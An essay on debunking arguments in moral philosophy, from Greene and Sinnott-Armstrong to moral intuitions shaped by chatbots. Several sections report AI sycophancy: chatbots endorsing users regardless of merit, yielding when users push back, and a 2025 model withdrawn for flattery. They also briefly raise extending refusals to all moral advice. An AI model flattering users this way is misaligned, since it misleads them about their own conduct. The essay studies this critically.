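# Debunking moral intuitions that language models have shaped

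## Moral intuitions, their causes, and how chatbots come to influence them

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses justification because of what caused it. In ethics, the usual targets are moral intuitions, the judgements about right and wrong that seem true to people before any reasoning. In the 2000s, the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used experimental psychology to argue that the causes of many such judgements should make people less confident in them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now another possible cause, because people ask them moral questions and sometimes come away with a different opinion.

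Suppose a woman lets slip to a colleague that a friend is getting divorced, and the friend finds out and stops answering her messages. The woman is unsure whether she did anything wrong, so she describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks. The chatbot replies that she did nothing wrong, that she spoke out of concern, and that the friend is probably taking the strain of the divorce out on her. A week later she remembers little of the conversation, but it now seems obvious to her that she did nothing wrong.

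Something close to the first half of this story has happened in an experiment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives in a single eight-turn conversation with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot ended up more convinced that they had been in the right, and less willing to make amends, than those who talked to the disapproving one. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the difference in confidence came from endorsement raising it and how much from disapproval lowering it. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the chat, so it is unclear whether the effect would have lasted.

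### Intuition, justification and defeat

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems true to a person without her having inferred it from other beliefs. On the evening of the chat, the woman might have defended herself by saying that the chatbot had cleared her. Her belief in her innocence would then have been inferred from a belief about the chatbot, so it would not have been an intuition. A week later, she no longer relies on what the chatbot said, and it simply seems true to her that she did nothing wrong in the quarrel.

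Many philosophers use the word "intuition" more narrowly. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of July 2026, describes the common view that an intuition is a "seeming", a state distinct from belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Similarly, a convinced utilitarian can believe that it would be right to kill one healthy person for organs that save five, while it still seems wrong to her. Experiments ask people to rate actions or state verdicts, and Bedke points out that it is unclear how far such reports capture what seems true to people and how far they capture what people have decided to believe. Studies of chatbots have the same problem because they measure judgements, only some of which will be intuitions in either sense.

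A belief is justified, roughly, when the person has something that indicates its truth, such as evidence or a reliable way of finding out. According to a principle that the philosopher Michael Huemer calls phenomenal conservatism, an intuition can justify a belief. If something seems true to you and you believe it on that basis, you have some justification for believing it, though later information may take the justification away. Stricter accounts require that the seeming come from a reliable process. On Huemer's view, the woman has some justification until she learns something about the chatbot that undermines it, whereas on the stricter view she may never have had any.

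Debunkers do not have to settle this dispute. In *Debunking arguments*, a survey of such arguments across philosophy, Korman (2019) notes that a debunker can grant that a belief was justified until the believer discovered its cause. On that reading, the argument removes justification only from people who have heard it, so a user who does not know that chatbots tend to flatter keeps her justification, however bad the process behind her belief.

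The damaging discovery is an undermining defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* calls this an "undercutting" defeater and gives the standard illustration. A visitor to a factory sees widgets on an assembly line that look red and believes that they are red. The superintendent then explains that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so. A rebutting defeater, by contrast, is a reason to think the belief is false. For example, someone sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the owner says that the field has no sheep in it. Defeat can also be partial, reducing a belief's justification without eliminating it.

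### The debunking schema

The philosopher Guy Kahane gave debunking arguments a simple form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). It has two premises:

- Causal premise: X explains why the person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not respond to whether p is true.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

A coin flip gives a clear example of the schema. Suppose the woman had decided whether she was innocent by tossing a coin, with heads meaning innocent, and had later forgotten the toss but kept the conviction. The coin would have come up heads whether or not she had betrayed a confidence. Once somebody reminds her of the toss, she is not justified in continuing to believe she is innocent just because it feels obvious. Real influences are seldom as unrelated to the truth as a coin toss, and the conditions on "off-track"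 need more care than this example suggests.

Korman puts the underlying idea in terms of explanation. If you believe a book about events on a distant planet, and then learn that the author wrote it as fiction with no access to news from any planet, you learn that nothing connects your beliefs to the events they are supposed to be about. A debunker can show that a belief lacks this connection by arguing that facts of the relevant kind could never explain anybody's beliefs, or by fully explaining the belief without appealing to the facts. Arguments about chatbots do the second. If a model would have endorsed the woman's conduct whatever she had done, then its endorsement explains her conviction, and what she owed her friend plays no part in the explanation.

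Debunking the woman's intuition does not commit the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or dismissing a claim because of where it came from, without looking at its merits. Someone who said "You got that from a chatbot, so it's wrong" would commit it. The debunker's conclusion is about whether the woman's belief is justified, and the origin of her intuition bears on that whenever the intuition is all she has to go on. The factory superintendent likewise commits no fallacy by mentioning the lamps. If she also has an argument, for instance that the friend had already announced the divorce to the whole office, debunking her intuition doesn't refute that argument, which is as good as its premises, whoever thought of it first.

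Debunking a belief does not show that it is false, either. As Korman says, beliefs with no connection to the facts may be accurate by chance. A flatterer, for example, is right whenever the person he praises deserves it. So the woman who discovers that the chatbot would have cleared her regardless still does not know whether she wronged her friend. But she had been discounting her friend's complaint because it clashed with something that seemed obvious. She no longer has that reason, so she now has to consider the complaint on its merits.

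All this assumes that there are moral truths for a belief to track. Moral realists accept this and hold that some moral facts obtain whatever anybody thinks about them. Anti-realists deny that, and some of them hold that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. The crudest version of this view would make debunking impossible here, because the chatbot would have changed the moral fact by changing the woman's attitude, and her new belief would be true. On a more plausible version, moral truth depends on what she would judge if she were fully informed and her judgements were consistent with one another. An influence is then off-track if it is unresponsive to what she would judge under those conditions. A reply that would have cleared her regardless of the friend's side of the story is off-track by this standard as well as the realist's. However, two informed and consistent people might still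 disagree, so the same influence could be off-track for one of them and not for the other.

The causal premise, that a chatbot shaped someone's moral intuition, is hard to establish. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of some 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Transcripts cannot show whether any of these users changed their minds, or whom they would have asked instead. Users' own accounts of what influenced them are also unreliable. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, an opinion piece by a researcher, describes a 2023 study in which people who had read a model's moral advice tended to follow it while denying that it had swayed them.

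Experiments avoid this problem by controlling what advice people receive, and they do find that the advice has an influence. It may work through the reasons in a reply or through deference, which is adopting a judgement because an adviser made it. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, argue that being convinced by reasons can help a person's moral understanding grow, while deference can hold it back. A debunker needs to know which occurred. If the woman adopted a good argument from the chatbot, its tendency to flatter people gives much less reason to doubt her belief than if she merely took its word.

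### How developers make a chatbot

Whether the process behind a chatbot's moral advice is off-track depends on how developers build the chatbot. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, developers have it predict the next word or word fragment throughout an enormous body of text. After each round of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue a sermon, an advice column or a quarrel on an internet forum, and its continuations reflect the moral opinions of the people who wrote such texts. But it makes a poor adviser, because it might respond to the woman's question with three more like it instead of an answer.

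So developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or earlier models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, various "reward signals" score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the best-known version of this step, the scores are based on the judgements of human raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Raters could not read every answer that training requires, so developers train a second model on their choices to predict which answers they would prefer.

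Human preference is only one of the signals used to train chatbots. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters a great deal. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, and the resulting model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Some of the grading no longer involves people. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had the model write two answers to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written statement of how the model should behave.

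A grader can look up the answer to a sum, but there is no answer key for whether the woman wronged her friend. A high score on that question means that a person approved of the answer, or that a model did on the basis of a text that people wrote. Raters with decent moral judgement will still tend to prefer answers that pick up on what matters in a case, such as whether the friend had asked for secrecy, and training on their choices can make the model more sensitive to it too. A debunker therefore has to find a particular point at which the training or use of a model stops being sensitive to moral truth. Researchers have documented four candidates.

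### Where the four distortions enter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user regardless of merit. Models learn it when the people who score their answers, including users, give higher marks to agreeable ones. OpenAI believes this is part of what happened in April 2025. Sycophancy can also arise during a conversation. The model has only one party's account of a quarrel, and the user can keep objecting to its verdict until it gives a more welcome one. Anthropic found more sycophancy in conversations where users pushed back.

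Homogenization is a narrowing of the range of views or expressions among people who use the same or similar models. Training makes it more likely, because reinforcement learning favours whatever kind of answer scores well, but the narrowing itself happens when many people ask one system similar questions. How far it spreads depends on how similar the systems are. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on models as advice-givers, cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas. If that holds generally, the users of one chatbot might grow more alike in their moral views without coming any closer to the users of another.

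The make-up of the raters whose judgements train a model causes distortion when their moral views differ from those of the people who rely on it. This distortion enters wherever developers use human judgement, in the example answers, in the comparisons between answers and, indirectly, in the models that learn to imitate raters. OpenAI does not describe its raters in its account of its training.

Finally, a model's refusal pattern is the set of requests it regularly declines or answers only with warnings. Developers create much of this pattern deliberately, through safety scores and written rules. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) raises the option of extending it to moral advice in general. Suppose the woman had asked beforehand whether it was all right to mention the divorce to her colleague, and the model had refused or given only warnings. She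 would have received no argument against mentioning it, but she might still have concluded that doing so would be wrong.

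## The arguments of Greene and Sinnott-Armstrong against moral intuitions

Greene and Sinnott-Armstrong developed their arguments before people asked chatbots moral questions. Greene was suspicious of intuitions that come from evolved emotional reactions, and Sinnott-Armstrong of intuitions that change when somebody rewords the question. Both cited experiments, and critics have attacked the experiments and the ethical conclusions drawn from them. Some of their arguments survive this criticism, and those also apply to language models.

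### The trolley cases

Greene starts from two thought experiments. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you hit a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path to stop it with his body. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although each act kills one person and saves five.

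Philosophers have mostly assumed that both reactions are sound and looked for a principle to justify them. One candidate is that it is wrong to use a person as a means of saving others. Pushing the man off the bridge uses his body to stop the trolley, while the death on the side track is only a side effect of turning it. Judith Jarvis Thomson replied with the loop case, in which the side track rejoins the main line just before the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley now uses that person as a means too, but most people still think it is acceptable.

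In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene offers a psychological explanation instead of a principle. He argues that the thought of pushing someone to his death triggers an alarmed emotional response, while the thought of hitting a switch does not, which leaves people free to weigh harms against benefits. He connects this to the division between consequentialists, who hold that only the consequences of an act ultimately matter, and deontologists, who hold that rights and duties can forbid an act even when it would have the best consequences. He calls approval of the switch "characteristically consequentialist" and disapproval of the push "characteristically deontological", whatever theory the person judging happens to hold. According to his dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses drive the characteristically deontological judgements, and conscious reasoning drives the characteristically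 consequentialist ones.

The first evidence came from two brain-scanning experiments with nine volunteers each, in which Greene and his colleagues compared dilemmas about harming someone "up close and personal" with dilemmas about more remote harm. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and the impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning. In a larger follow-up, they studied hard personal dilemmas, such as whether villagers hiding from soldiers may smother a crying baby who would give them all away. The reasoning areas were more active when people answered yes than when they answered no. Other researchers found that patients with damage to a region involved in social emotion approve of such sacrifices more often than other people.

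Greene believes the alarm evolved in our ancestors, who could hit, push and strangle each other but could not kill with a switch. Peter Singer concluded in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method available a million years ago or by one that became available two centuries ago. Berker quotes the passage in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009).

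A deontologist might reply that the alarm happens to go off in the right places. Greene answers with a story about a friend, Alice, who praises some of her dates for their wit or kindness and complains that others are self-absorbed. After scores of dates, you notice that she has liked everybody over six foot four and nobody under it. You can conclude that she is rationalizing without examining her views on wit, because height predicts her verdicts and has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives. Greene thinks deontological philosophers are in Alice's position, since their theories of rights forbid the things that upset us and permit those that don't.

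### The effect of personal force

"Up close and personal" was a loose description, and Greene's first attempt to define it failed. A later experiment, published in 2009, isolated one ingredient. Separate groups of people judged four versions of the footbridge case, and Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress that he circulated as a reply to his critic, gives the results:

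| Version | What the agent does | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard footbridge | Pushes the stranger off with his hands | 31% |
| Footbridge pole | Pushes the stranger off with a pole | 33% |
| Footbridge switch | Opens a trapdoor with a switch next to the stranger | 59% |
| Remote footbridge | Opens the trapdoor with a switch away from the bridge | 63% |

Touching the victim made no significant difference, and neither did distance. Approval roughly doubled when the agent stopped using his own muscles to move the victim, a factor that Greene calls personal force. From this he builds a short argument:

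- Descriptive premise: personal force strongly influences people's judgements of trolley cases.
- Normative premise: personal force makes no difference to whether such acts are acceptable.
- Conclusion: people's judgements of trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

In Kahane's schema, the experiment supplies the causal premise, and the normative premise is the reason for calling the process off-track. Most people seem willing to grant the normative premise. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people who recognize that force influenced their judgements often reject it as morally irrelevant, and one participant admitted to having been fooled.

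The conclusion is rightly modest. Personal force does not account for all the opposition to killing the stranger, because 37% still objected when the agent used a remote switch. Greene also found that people are sensitive to whether a victim dies as a means or as a side effect, a distinction many philosophers consider highly relevant. The experiment therefore shows that something irrelevant affects the judgements, but not how much of the remaining disapproval responds to something that matters.

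### Greene's direct and indirect routes

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, distinguishes two ways for psychology to bear on ethics. In what he calls the direct route, psychologists find that a judgement responds to some factor, and we recognize that the factor should not count. The personal-force argument is an example. In his simplest illustration, research indicates that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. Together with the premise that race ought not to affect these decisions, this implies that the juries make at least some bad ones.

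Nearly everyone already thinks a jury's racial bias is wrong, so Greene adds a case that challenges people's values. A brother and sister, separated as children, meet as adults, fall in love and take reliable precautions against having a child. Many people feel that the relationship is wrong. Suppose this feeling evolved because inbreeding produces genetic disease. That danger is absent here, so Greene concludes that we ought not to condemn the couple if the feeling is our only reason for doing so.

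The indirect route does not require anyone to identify an irrelevant factor. Greene compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for portraits and landscapes because the manufacturer has learned from many earlier photographs, but a photographer attempting something new has to adjust the camera by hand. Our emotional reactions likewise embody trial and error, whether our own, our culture's or our ancestors'. With global warming, Greene points out, humanity is still in the middle of its first trial. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

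- Automatic emotional responses mainly support characteristically deontological judgements, and conscious reasoning mainly supports characteristically consequentialist ones.
- When a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of it, we should rely less on automatic responses and more on reasoning. Otherwise we are counting on what Greene calls a cognitive miracle.
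- A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the non-moral facts. The trolley cases qualify.
- So in such cases we should distrust the intuitions that favour deontology, which gives consequentialism an advantage.

### How much work the science does

Berker objects that the scientific findings in these arguments don't help support their conclusions. He first rejects three inferences from the science. Deontological intuitions could be emotional and still trustworthy, since emotions may be a way of noticing moral truths. Showing that they are quick rules of thumb wouldn't discredit them either, since we could tell that a moral rule of thumb was giving wrong answers only if we already knew the right ones. And an evolutionary origin can't count against deontological intuitions alone, because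 our capacity for consequentialist judgement presumably evolved too.

Berker considers the remaining argument, from morally irrelevant factors, the best of the four. Its crucial premise is that the factors that make a dilemma personal are morally irrelevant. No brain scan could establish this, so the premise has to rest on an intuition about what matters morally. According to Berker, the argument then depends on that intuition, and it would make no difference if deontological judgements turned out not to be emotional at all.

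Greene accepts that his argument needs a moral premise and could do without the brain scans, but he denies that this makes science unnecessary. In the jury example, we can't conclude anything about juries from the premise that race is irrelevant until somebody finds out whether race affects their decisions. The same goes for personal force. Nobody knew without experiments that replacing a push with a trapdoor would double the rate of approval, and many people who gave the lower rating would have denied that muscle power had anything to do with it. Greene has the stronger case on this point, because his argument needs both premises, and deontologists and consequentialists can share the moral one.

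Berker's second objection is harder to answer. Even if some deontological intuitions respond to an irrelevant factor, consequentialist judgements might be just as defective because they ignore relevant ones, such as the fact that the five and the one are separate people, whose interests we may not simply add together. Greene replies that consequentialists consider only the number of deaths in trolley cases, so personal force cannot be misleading them. This doesn't show that only the number of deaths matters, and a deontologist will say that consequentialists are wrong to ignore everything else. The finding about personal force is therefore evidence against a set of judgements about trolley cases, but it is far from enough to decide between two moral theories.

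Berker also doubted the experiment because he suspected that people who disapproved of pushing were partly imagining that it might not work. That would be a good reason to disapprove. Greene answers that he and his colleagues had asked participants about such expectations and controlled for them. This shrank the gap between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

### Whether the origin of an intuition matters at all

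Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, argues that neither of Greene's routes succeeds. To decide whether we should condemn all incest, for example, we need to identify something bad about it, such as a threat to family relationships or a failure of respect. If we find such a reason, the condemnation is justified. If we look and find none, we should probably stop condemning it. The evolutionary explanation of our disgust affects neither conclusion, and at most prompts us to ask the question, which we could have asked anyway.

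Lott treats the indirect route in the same way. His example is the doctrine of double effect, according to which intended harm is harder to justify than equal harm that is merely foreseen. Greene regards the doctrine as merely a summary of automatic reactions. But Lott points out that philosophers have defended it on independent grounds. Warren Quinn argued that a person who harms others as a means treats them as material for his own plans, which violates an ideal of free and equal people living together. If Quinn is right, the doctrine is justified however our intuitions arose. If no such defence works, we have reason to doubt the doctrine even without the psychological evidence.

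The best reply to Lott draws on Huemer's view that something's seeming wrong already gives you some justification for believing that it is wrong. Lott's dilemma leaves this out, because he assumes that an inclination to judge counts for little until somebody supplies a value to back it up. If Huemer is right, a person who condemns the couple but can't say why would start out with some justification. She would lose it on learning that the feeling evolved to prevent a danger that is absent here, so the science would change what she is justified in believing.

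The disagreement matters less for the woman whose chatbot told her she had not wronged her friend. On either view, once she knows the chatbot would have said this whether or not it was true, she needs a reason to believe it that does not depend on how obvious her innocence seems.

Lott himself leaves room for the narrower claim, and his concession is all the personal-force argument requires. He grants that cognitive science may matter when it shows that our judgements are partly influenced by factors we ourselves consider irrelevant, and he gives personal force as an example. He thinks this influence reveals a lack of self-awareness but does not make deontologists into Alices.

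### The evidence for two kinds of thinking

The indirect route depends much more on the dual-process theory, since it concludes that we should distrust a whole type of judgement because of how the mind produces it. The evidence for that theory is weaker than it first looked. Greene's early papers reported that people took longer to approve of personal harm than to reject it, about 6.8 seconds against 5.0, as though they had to overcome an emotional objection first. Berker pointed out that the "dilemmas" included cases that nearly everybody rejects at once, such as an architect wondering whether to push his hated boss off a building, and that these cases made rejections look fast in general. Greene accepts that the reaction times from 2001 lend his theory no additional support.

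The sorting of the dilemmas was also doubtful. Berker reports that Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional moral philosophers to classify them. A majority saw a choice between a consequentialist and a deontological option in only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of the 22 impersonal ones. Comparing brain scans from the two sets of dilemmas is therefore a poor guide to how deontological and consequentialist thinking differ.

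Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, identifies a deeper confound. In the footbridge case, the consequentialist answer is also the counterintuitive one. If people who give it show signs of effort, this might be because they are reasoning about consequences or because they are going against a strong intuition. To tell these apart, researchers need cases in which the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one. Kant gave an example when he claimed that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Kahane and his colleagues separated the two factors in a brain-scanning study and found that brain activity correlated with whether a judgement was intuitive, regardless of whether it was consequentialist or deontological.

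Kahane adds that the people who approve of pushing the stranger are not very consequentialist. When asked whether the act is permissible or required, they nearly always call it permissible. A strict utilitarian, who thinks we must always do what produces the most well-being overall, would call it required. Almost all the evidence also concerns cases like the footbridge, so we can infer little from it about how people think about promises, lies or punishment.

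Greene has several replies. In a 2008 study, a distracting task slowed consequentialist judgements but not deontological ones, as his theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the distraction should make consequentialist judgements rarer, but it did not. In another experiment, people who first worked through trick mathematics problems, which teach you to distrust your first answer, gave more consequentialist answers to moral dilemmas. Kahane's account predicts that result equally well, since distrusting your first answer to the footbridge case leads you to the consequentialist one.

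A better test would compare two judgements that are equally intuitive. In 2010 Greene described such a test, then unpublished, which compared disapproval of pushing the stranger with disapproval of turning a trolley away from one person and onto five. Both verdicts seem obvious, but rejecting the push was associated with activity in a brain area linked to emotion, and rejecting the turn with activity in an area linked to reasoning. Paxton, Bruni and Greene (2013) also published an empirical reply to Kahane's group, questioning whether the supposedly counterintuitive deontological judgements were counterintuitive. The two groups' results conflict, and the dual-process theory is too unsettled to support a general distrust of deontological intuitions.

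Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, objects that Greene's notion of an unfamiliar problem is too unclear to support his argument. Trolleys are rare, but people have long experience of sacrificing one person's interests to those of a group, and it is hard to say which description should decide whether the footbridge case is familiar. Disagreement is also a poor sign of unfamiliarity, since people have argued for centuries about familiar problems such as when to tell a lie.

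### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing

Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some people are justified in some moral beliefs without needing support from anything else they believe. In *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), he relies mainly on framing effects, which are changes in judgement caused only by the wording of a case or the order in which cases are presented. His argument does not favour one moral theory over another or depend on how the brain works.

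The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. In one wording, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the other wording, 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, and the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The two wordings describe the same outcomes, but 72% of the people who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

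If one programme is better than the other, about half of these answers were wrong, whichever programme it is. But the participants were stating which programme they favoured, so some may have thought both acceptable. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave participants moral dilemmas in which one group of people or another would die. Half of the participants read versions phrased in terms of killing and half read versions phrased in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced the answers. The order of the dilemmas also influenced them in some cases.

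Sinnott-Armstrong's argument has five steps:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where these are unreliable, and they ought to know this, they are not justified in holding them without inferential confirmation, which is support from other beliefs that they are justified in holding.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. In many circumstances, moral intuitions are subject to framing effects.
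4. We ought to know that they are.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.

The second step assumes that merely rewording the description of an act can't change whether it is right or wrong. If wording changes a person's verdict, her verdict would be wrong under one of the descriptions, and she can't tell by introspection whether that is the one she was given. The fourth step limits the argument to people who have, or should have, heard of the evidence, so a medieval peasant, for example, may still rely on his intuitions.

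Sinnott-Armstrong draws a much broader conclusion from these circumstances, that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially" (quoted in *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology). He reaches it by arguing that an informed person should assume any given intuition has a large chance of being wrong until she has some special reason to think it belongs to a more reliable class.

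Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong’s Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, discusses an example that Sinnott-Armstrong later used to defend this move. Suppose that 60% of the wine sold in California was made there. If you buy a glass knowing nothing else about it, you should put the probability that it is Californian at 0.6. If you learn that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, you should lower that probability. But if you only take a sip and it strikes you as Californian, you should stay at 0.6 unless you are an experienced taster. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks a moral intuition is like the novice's impression. To rely on it, you need evidence that intuitions of this kind are usually right, and once you have that evidence, other beliefs are supporting your intuition.

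### Objections to the general conclusion

The comparison needs a statistic about moral beliefs like the 60% for wine, and nobody has one. Hermann objects that the experiments show at most what can interfere with true moral belief, not that moral beliefs in general are often wrong. Researchers choose dilemmas on which people waver, because a question that everybody answers the same way would reveal no framing effect. So it would be odd to use the results to estimate the chance that you are mistaken in believing that killing an innocent person for fun is wrong.

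Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that this belief does belong to a safer class, and that by saying so we have given the confirmation he demanded. That is a fair answer, but it makes his demand easy to meet for most of the moral beliefs people live by. The demand then remains serious only in difficult or disputed cases.

A second line of criticism concerns what counts as inferential support. Ballantyne and Thurow (2013), in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, argue that Sinnott-Armstrong relies on a dubious assumption about defeat. To see where one might resist him, suppose that the visitor to the widget factory hears about the red lamps and then learns that the superintendent switched them off before she arrived. She may go back to believing that the widgets are red because they look red. Her knowledge about the lamps removes a doubt but need not become her reason for the belief. An intuition might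 likewise justify a belief by itself again once a person has dealt with the evidence about framing. This would save intuitionism as a theory of justification, but somebody with an unexamined intuition would still have to deal with the doubt before she could go on relying on it.

The lecture notes compare moral intuition with eyesight. People's judgements of how far away an object is can depend on whether somebody else is standing in the scene, but nobody concludes that we can't see how far away things are. Whether framing effects debunk moral intuitions depends on how large and how common the effects are, which remains in dispute. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), including Sinnott-Armstrong, reject the philosopher Joshua May's claim that framing changes only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong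 observe in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that earlier experiments compared different groups of people and so could not accurately measure how far individuals shift. Training does not remove the problem, since professional philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases also vary with the order of presentation, although there is some evidence that ethicists resist certain other framing effects better than laypeople.

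People can be right to change their minds when a case is presented differently. One explanation of order effects in trolley cases is that the first scenario draws attention to some part of the causal structure of the second. Somebody who has just considered the footbridge case may notice for the first time that turning the trolley in the switch case also kills a person who was in no danger. If that feature matters, the order has helped her judge the switch case. A framing effect counts against a judgement only if the two presentations give the person the same morally relevant information and make it equally easy to notice.

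### What carries over to language models

Researchers can examine the influence of a chatbot using the method of Greene's personal-force experiment. They would change one feature, keep everything else the same, see whether people's judgements change, and then ask whether that feature could make a moral difference. They would not need the dual-process theory, the notion of an unfamiliar problem or an answer to Berker's charge that consequentialists overlook things that matter, all of which Greene's case against deontology requires.

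The experiment by Cheng and colleagues on the endorsing and the disapproving chatbot already has this form. Which chatbot participants talked to had no bearing on how they had behaved in the original conflict, yet it affected how convinced they were that they had been in the right. The moral premise is about as safe as the one about race and juries. Deontologists and consequentialists can agree that how well a woman treated her friend does not depend on which program she later discusses it with. Berker would be right that this premise comes from armchair reflection, but nobody is likely to dispute it.

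Which chatbot a person uses is an irrelevant factor, but a chatbot, unlike the trapdoor, may give them a good argument. Greene's test therefore applies most clearly to changes of opinion that came from deference to the chatbot.

Sinnott-Armstrong contributes a test for instability, in which a model judges the same quarrel in two wordings that contain the same facts. If its verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and we can know this without deciding who behaved badly or which feature of the wording caused the contradiction. Users who adopt the verdicts will make the same error. Unlike the participants in a framing study, they may not waver, because each has seen only one wording and received one confident answer.

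An adviser can pass this test and still be untrustworthy. A chatbot that tells every user they did nothing wrong would pass, because it would give the woman the same verdict however she phrased her story. Its fault would show if her friend described the same quarrel from the other side and was also told they did nothing wrong. The verdict would then depend on who was asking, which is the sort of irrelevant factor that Greene's method can detect.

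The two tests also give a user different information. If the woman learns that the chatbot favours whoever is asking, she knows which way it is likely to have misled her, and can take her friend's complaint more seriously. If she learns only that its verdict depends on trivial choices of wording, she has no reason to favour either side. She needs other evidence, and could start by asking her friend what happened.

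## What makes an influence off-track, and how large it must be

Nearly every belief has some causes unrelated to whether it is true. If the woman's phone battery had been flat that evening, she would not have asked the chatbot about her quarrel and might never have become sure of her innocence, but nobody would count the charged battery as a reason to doubt her. Debunkers need to tell damaging causes, which weaken a belief's justification, from harmless ones. They also need to know how much a damaging cause contributed, because a slight influence may leave most of the justification in place.

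### Kahane's three cases

Kahane contrasts three people whose beliefs have causes of this kind. One is a doting mother who believes her son is exceptionally gifted because she loves him. She would believe the same of an ordinary son, and if a nurse had swapped him with another baby in the hospital, she would now believe it of the other boy. Her love is an off-track process because it would have produced the belief whatever the boy was like.

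Einstein's belief in relativity also has an irrelevant cause, his lack of musical talent. If he had been a better violinist, he might have made a career of music and never worked on physics. But his lack of talent only led him to physics. He reached his conclusions by reasoning about the subject, and more musical talent would have left him with no opinion about relativity rather than the opposite one.

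Marx suffered from a painful skin disease, which may have helped to turn him against capitalism. If that were the whole explanation, he would be in no better position than the mother. But if he later found good reasons for his view and came to hold it because of them, the disease explains only why he first turned against capitalism. Having reasons isn't enough, since many people can give reasons that play no part in what they believe. Greene's Alice commented on the wit of every man she dated, but her verdicts still depended on their height. Marx differs from Alice if he would have changed his mind had his arguments turned out to be bad.

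Kahane concludes from such cases that an off-track process debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for processes that do track the truth. This demanding condition fits arguments meant to remove a belief's justification altogether. If the mother's opinion rests partly on love and partly on her son's school reports, learning about the effect of love should make her less confident without making her opinion worthless. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, set the somewhat weaker condition that the defective process must be the main basis of the belief, and they accept that a lesser influence can still lower the belief's justification to some degree.

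### When an irrelevant cause leads to good reasoning

Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, argues that a belief is not off-track merely because some irrelevant change would have reversed it, although she had relied on that test in earlier work. Suppose an experimenter makes you angry and then gives you a story about someone's conduct. Your anger makes you engage with the story, so you think carefully about whether anybody suffered and whether it was unjust, and you conclude that the main character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had cheered you up instead, you would have daydreamed and absent-mindedly decided that the conduct was fine. Your verdict depended on your mood, but you reached it by careful reasoning, and that reasoning is no worse because you would have been careless in a different mood.

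Debunkers therefore need more than an experiment in which an irrelevant factor changes people's answers, however large the change. They also have to describe the process through which the factor works and show that this process is defective.

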